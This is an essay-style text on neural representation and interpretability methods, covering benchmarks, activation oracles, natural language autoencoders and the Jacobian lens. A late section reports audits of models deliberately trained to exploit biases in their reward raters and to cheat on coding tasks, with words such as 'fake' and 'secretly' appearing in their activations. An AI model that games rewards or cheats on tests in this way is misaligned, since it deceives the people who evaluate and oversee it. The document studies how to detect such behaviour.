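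In an essay presented on The Brains Blog, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa accept that "neuronal representation" is ambiguous but deny that this makes the concept defective. They see the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. This kind of pluralism is attractive early in research. Neuroscientists who find that a region's activity correlates with the presence of faces can report it as a representation before anyone knows what later regions do with the signal, and others can then investigate its use.

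A realist can accept that "represents" has several meanings and still insist that researchers specify which one they mean, so that nobody mistakes a correlation for evidence that the system uses the information. Even if everyone agreed that "represents" requires both information and use, they would still have to decide whether the frog's internal state represents food or small dark things.

### How much indeterminacy is acceptable

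Shea expects simple systems to have fairly indeterminate contents. Nothing in the frog distinguishes "fly" from "flying nutritious object", and both contents explain its success equally well, so he sees no reason to choose between them. He leaves open whether the frog's representation has a precise content that our words don't quite fit or several equally correct contents.

More complicated systems allow fewer rival descriptions, because the contents of their parts have to fit together. In the experiment where monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, one state might represent that most of the dots are red, or that red covers most of the display. Another state, which registers the current rule, might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots, or that it depends on the colour covering the most area. We can choose the first reading for both states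 or the second for both. If we mix them, we can't explain why the monkey's choices earn rewards.

Indeterminacy between rival contents is a problem only when they differ on whether something we want to explain counts as a success or a failure. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its internal state represents "fly", but not if it represents "small dark moving thing". Someone who wants to use a truth direction to detect a model's false statements needs to know whether it will also flag true statements that people rarely write.

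When two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, we may need more evidence to choose between them, or there may be no fact about which is correct. Suppose a direction in a model's activations could represent either that a statement is true or that it is likely. If the model's later layers respond differently to true statements and likely ones, testing a better set of statements should reveal the difference. But if nothing in the model's training or processing ever separated the two, there may be no further fact for an experiment to find. Training the model on cases where they differ could then give the direction a more definite content.

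## Checking the methods on systems whose workings are known

Nobody can look up whether a frog's cells represent flies or whether a direction in a language model represents truth, so a method could regularly give plausible but false answers for years without anyone noticing. One remedy is to test the method on a system whose designers know what each part does. If the method fails there, we have little reason to trust it on a brain, which is more complicated. Success is weaker evidence, since the method may work only because the designed system is simple.

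### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to the chip in an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at once and disable any of them. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours, although they simulated only the start-up of each.

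Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might add the numbers held in two registers, which are small temporary stores. The adding circuit is made of simpler circuits that each add two binary digits and pass on a carry. A successful analysis would lead towards this description.

Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but someone who didn't know the design might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

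Other analyses were misleading in similar ways.

| Analysis | Apparent finding | Known design |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | There are several types | There is one physical type, connected in different ways |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned transistors examined have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness |
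| Averaging activity within regions | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (a store for results) doesn't influence the registers | It does |

Some results were correct. The last analysis, for example, found that the registers influence the accumulator. Jonas and Kording then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 known signals. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. The chip does use these variables, but knowing this doesn't explain how it adds two numbers or chooses its next instruction.

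### What the result implies for brains

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. They accept that neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel much more, and that a large mammal's brain has much more functional specialisation than this chip. But they see little reason to expect the same analyses to be more meaningful on a brain, since the chip is smaller and has no noise, and researchers can run any experiment on it.

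The difference in specialisation matters more than they acknowledge, at least for lesion experiments. A general-purpose processor uses the same adding circuits for every game, so nobody should expect to find a part dedicated to one game. But silencing area MT in monkeys impaired their judgements of motion only in the affected part of the visual field, which would be hard to explain if MT were as general as an adder.

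Brains also react to damage in ways that a chip can't, which makes lesions harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a region involved in song disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The brief silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself contributed.

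The chip experiment is a better argument against starting with recordings than against Shea's whole procedure. Jonas and Kording didn't isolate a task or propose algorithms for it, and starting a video game involves many computations at once. They acknowledge that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that someone who understood binary numbers might be able to look for an adder.

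Suppose the chip only added numbers. A researcher who suspected binary addition could predict the effect of blocking the carry from the lowest digit. Adding 3 + 1, which is 11 + 01 in binary, should give 2 instead of 4. Adding 2 + 1 should still give 3, because it needs no carry. A transistor whose loss caused exactly this pattern of errors would be a good candidate for part of the carry circuit.

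### Networks built around a known algorithm

A microprocessor is a poor test for methods designed for neural networks, so researchers have built networks whose algorithms they know. One way is to write a program and compile it into a network's weights. In *Tracr*, David Lindner and colleagues (2023) introduced a compiler that does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to computations that a transformer's attention heads and other layers can perform.

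For example, a program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the sequence "x a x b", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The program creates a variable that is 1 for each x and 0 for any other token, then averages this variable over the tokens so far. The compiler sets one layer's weights to compute the first variable and uses an attention head to compute the average. It gives each variable its own directions in the activation vectors, so researchers can check whether a method has correctly identified the state for "this token is an x".

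Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, in which several variables often share the same units. A method could therefore succeed on compiled networks and fail on an ordinary language model.

The alternative is to train a network to match an algorithm, as Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The researchers decide in advance which units should hold each variable. During training, they make interchange interventions on those units and adjust the network's weights to bring its answers closer to the algorithm's. An alignment search instead adjusts the mapping and leaves the network unchanged.

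One weakness is that the network might also compute the variable somewhere else. *InterpBench* (2024), a set of test networks by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, therefore also requires that units with no assigned role have no effect on the output. Researchers can then penalise a method for including irrelevant parts as well as for missing relevant ones.

### A benchmark for finding circuits and variables

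*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, is the main attempt to compare methods on the same tasks. Half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the connections a network needs for a task. The best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, or learned which connections to keep.

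The other half of the benchmark is closer to the question of content. It tests whether a method, given a variable from a proposed algorithm, can locate that variable in the network's activations. Methods are scored with interchange interventions, and distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's individual units.

This comparison somewhat favors alignment search, which is trained on examples of what changing the variable should do, while an autoencoder is trained without information about which variable researchers will look for. Still, if an autoencoder's features were the network's own variables, they should have been easier to match to an algorithm than single units, so the result is a reason to be cautious about treating them that way.

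Most of the benchmark's tasks use ordinary language models, so the algorithms they are tested for are only hypotheses. For example, nobody built a carry variable into Llama, and the earlier experiments on parasite features suggest that a search can appear to find one that the model doesn't normally use. A high score on such a task shows that a method can control the model in the way the algorithm predicts, but only a network built around the algorithm can be used to check whether the method has found variables the network actually uses.

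### Models that answer questions about activations

Newer tools describe internal states in ordinary language, without requiring the researcher to choose a variable first. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. The researcher takes one or more activation vectors from the target model and inserts them into the oracle's prompt, beside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, each inserted vector v changes the activation h at its place in the prompt to

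h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation it joins.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions the target model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require the oracle to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from. In each case the right answer comes from the text. The training data contain no examples of correct statements about what an activation represents, because nobody has such examples.

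This leads to a problem known as text inversion. An oracle might reconstruct the target model's input from the activations and then answer the question from that text alone. Its answer could be correct about the text without revealing anything about what the target model had computed. A powerful decoder has the same weakness.

Researchers test for this by planting information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internal states. In another test, Karvonen's team trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered questions about details such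 as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

The oracles therefore extract some information that isn't in the text, but most of their answers on these tests were wrong. They also give wrong answers as readily as right ones, because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems. They trained oracles on questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the preceding text alone. With this and other changes, the score on their own tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. However, even after further training on specific tasks, the oracles consistently failed to outperform simple linear decoders. An oracle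 may therefore have no advantage over a linear decoder when researchers can specify a question in advance and collect examples for it.

The researchers also found an easy way to filter out wrong answers by asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of the ten answers agreed, 94.3% of those were right, but they had to discard about four fifths of the cases. Agreement is less reliable if an oracle has a consistent bias. Oracles based on the model Qwen often answered "no" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activations were, so their answers would have agreed even when they were wrong.

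### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder does not need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns an activation vector into a paragraph of text, and the other reconstructs the vector from the paragraph. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close to the original. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

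A good reconstruction doesn't show that the paragraph is true. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which words have unusual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discouraged this by first training the models on summaries of texts and then penalising large departures from ordinary wording, but the reward itself doesn't require the text to be accurate or even readable.

The descriptions contain some false details. For example, if a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the description may say that the passage names a particular king when it doesn't. The king's name may still help the second model, because it suggests the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

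Anyone can detect these errors by checking the passage, but claims about the model's own processing are harder to check. As *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out, a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but we can't rule it out.

One way to check a description of a model's activation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and converted the original and edited versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation produced endings such as "a ferocious mouse", but only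 about half the time. This is fair evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, though it doesn't support everything else in the description.

A description of an internal state can also lead researchers to evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had been left in their original language. The data was faulty whether or not the descriptions were accurate, so the finding didn't depend on trusting them.

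### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Jacobian lens", a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It doesn't use a second language model to write descriptions.

Suppose we make a small change to the activation h at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors for the current token and the tokens after it. For very small changes, the size of each effect is proportional to the size of the change, so a matrix can describe the relationship. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this matrix for many positions in 1,000 samples of text and took the average, J. They then calculate

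softmax(W × norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging matters because it separates words that the activation generally makes more likely from words that it makes more likely only in one particular sentence.

Two older tools also produce lists of tokens. The "logit lens" applies W directly to h, as if every layer used the same directions for the same things. For each layer, the "tuned lens" learns the adjustment that best predicts the model's final output.

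Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model should need an intermediate idea that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For instance, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model should first identify a spider. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate words higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens often skipped the intermediate idea and showed the answer, because it is trained to predict the output.

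They also tested whether the model uses these directions. When they swapped the part of the activation for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate ideas took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the direction for "spider" didn't already contain some of the answer. Swaps were less reliable in a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 succeeded. Most failures occurred when the original idea was only weakly present.

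### Planted objectives and misleading word lists

Gurnee and colleagues then examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit biases in the systems that rate its answers. On unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared for a similar model without this training, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the trained model. But the researchers already knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

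Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared as it began to answer harmless requests for code, which they interpret as a sign of deceptive intent. However, these words were already common before the model learned to cheat, when it had only been trained on documents about cheating. At least at that stage, the words might therefore reflect a topic that the model had come to associate with coding. Training a model on documents that describe the same cheating but condemn it could distinguish between these explanations.

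Other experiments in the paper reveal more ways in which a list of words can mislead:

- The listed idea may have no effect on the task. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but exchanging it for "French" made no difference and the model went on writing fluent Spanish. The same exchange did change its answer when the researchers asked which language the passage was in.
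- The lens may miss something the model uses. The model could break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of their length, without any number appearing in the lens.
- The list doesn't say how the ideas are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts, and a phrase such as "prompt injection" appears only as separate words.

A reader can also overinterpret a single striking word. When the researchers told a model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the forbidden idea nearly always appeared in the lens, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the model had noticed its failure, because the instruction itself might have produced the word. The model almost never suppressed the idea, so there were too few successes to compare with the failures.

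### What a description can and cannot replace

These tools can greatly reduce the work of proposing algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. A model could add the numbers in brackets first, which gives 21, then 42, then 49. Or it could double 4 and 17 separately, which gives 8 and 34. The lens ranked 21 first, then 42 in later layers and 49 near the end. This favours the first algorithm, and the method doesn't require researchers to train a separate decoder for each number.

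The tools can also save time in gathering evidence, because one question or one matrix can replace many specialised decoders. They still need controls, such as planted facts that the text doesn't contain. The lens missed the line lengths that the model was using, so the absence of a word from the lens's output is weak evidence that a model lacks the corresponding state.

To match an algorithm to the model's processes, researchers have to change the states and check the consequences, because a description alone can't establish the match. If the model uses 21 to compute 42, then replacing 21 with 22 early enough should change the answer to 51, and replacing 42 with 43 should change it to 50. Replacing 21 after the model has finished with it should change nothing. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with interventions that each number matters at about the depth where the lens shows it.

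A description also can't settle which behaviour we need to explain, because a list of words doesn't show what training rewarded or what would count as a mistake. This limits what we can learn from it about content. The word "reward" in the lens might mean that the model expects a reward, that it is trying to get one, or only that rewards are relevant. To decide between these, we still need to know how the model's later stages use the state and how that use helps the model succeed at its task.
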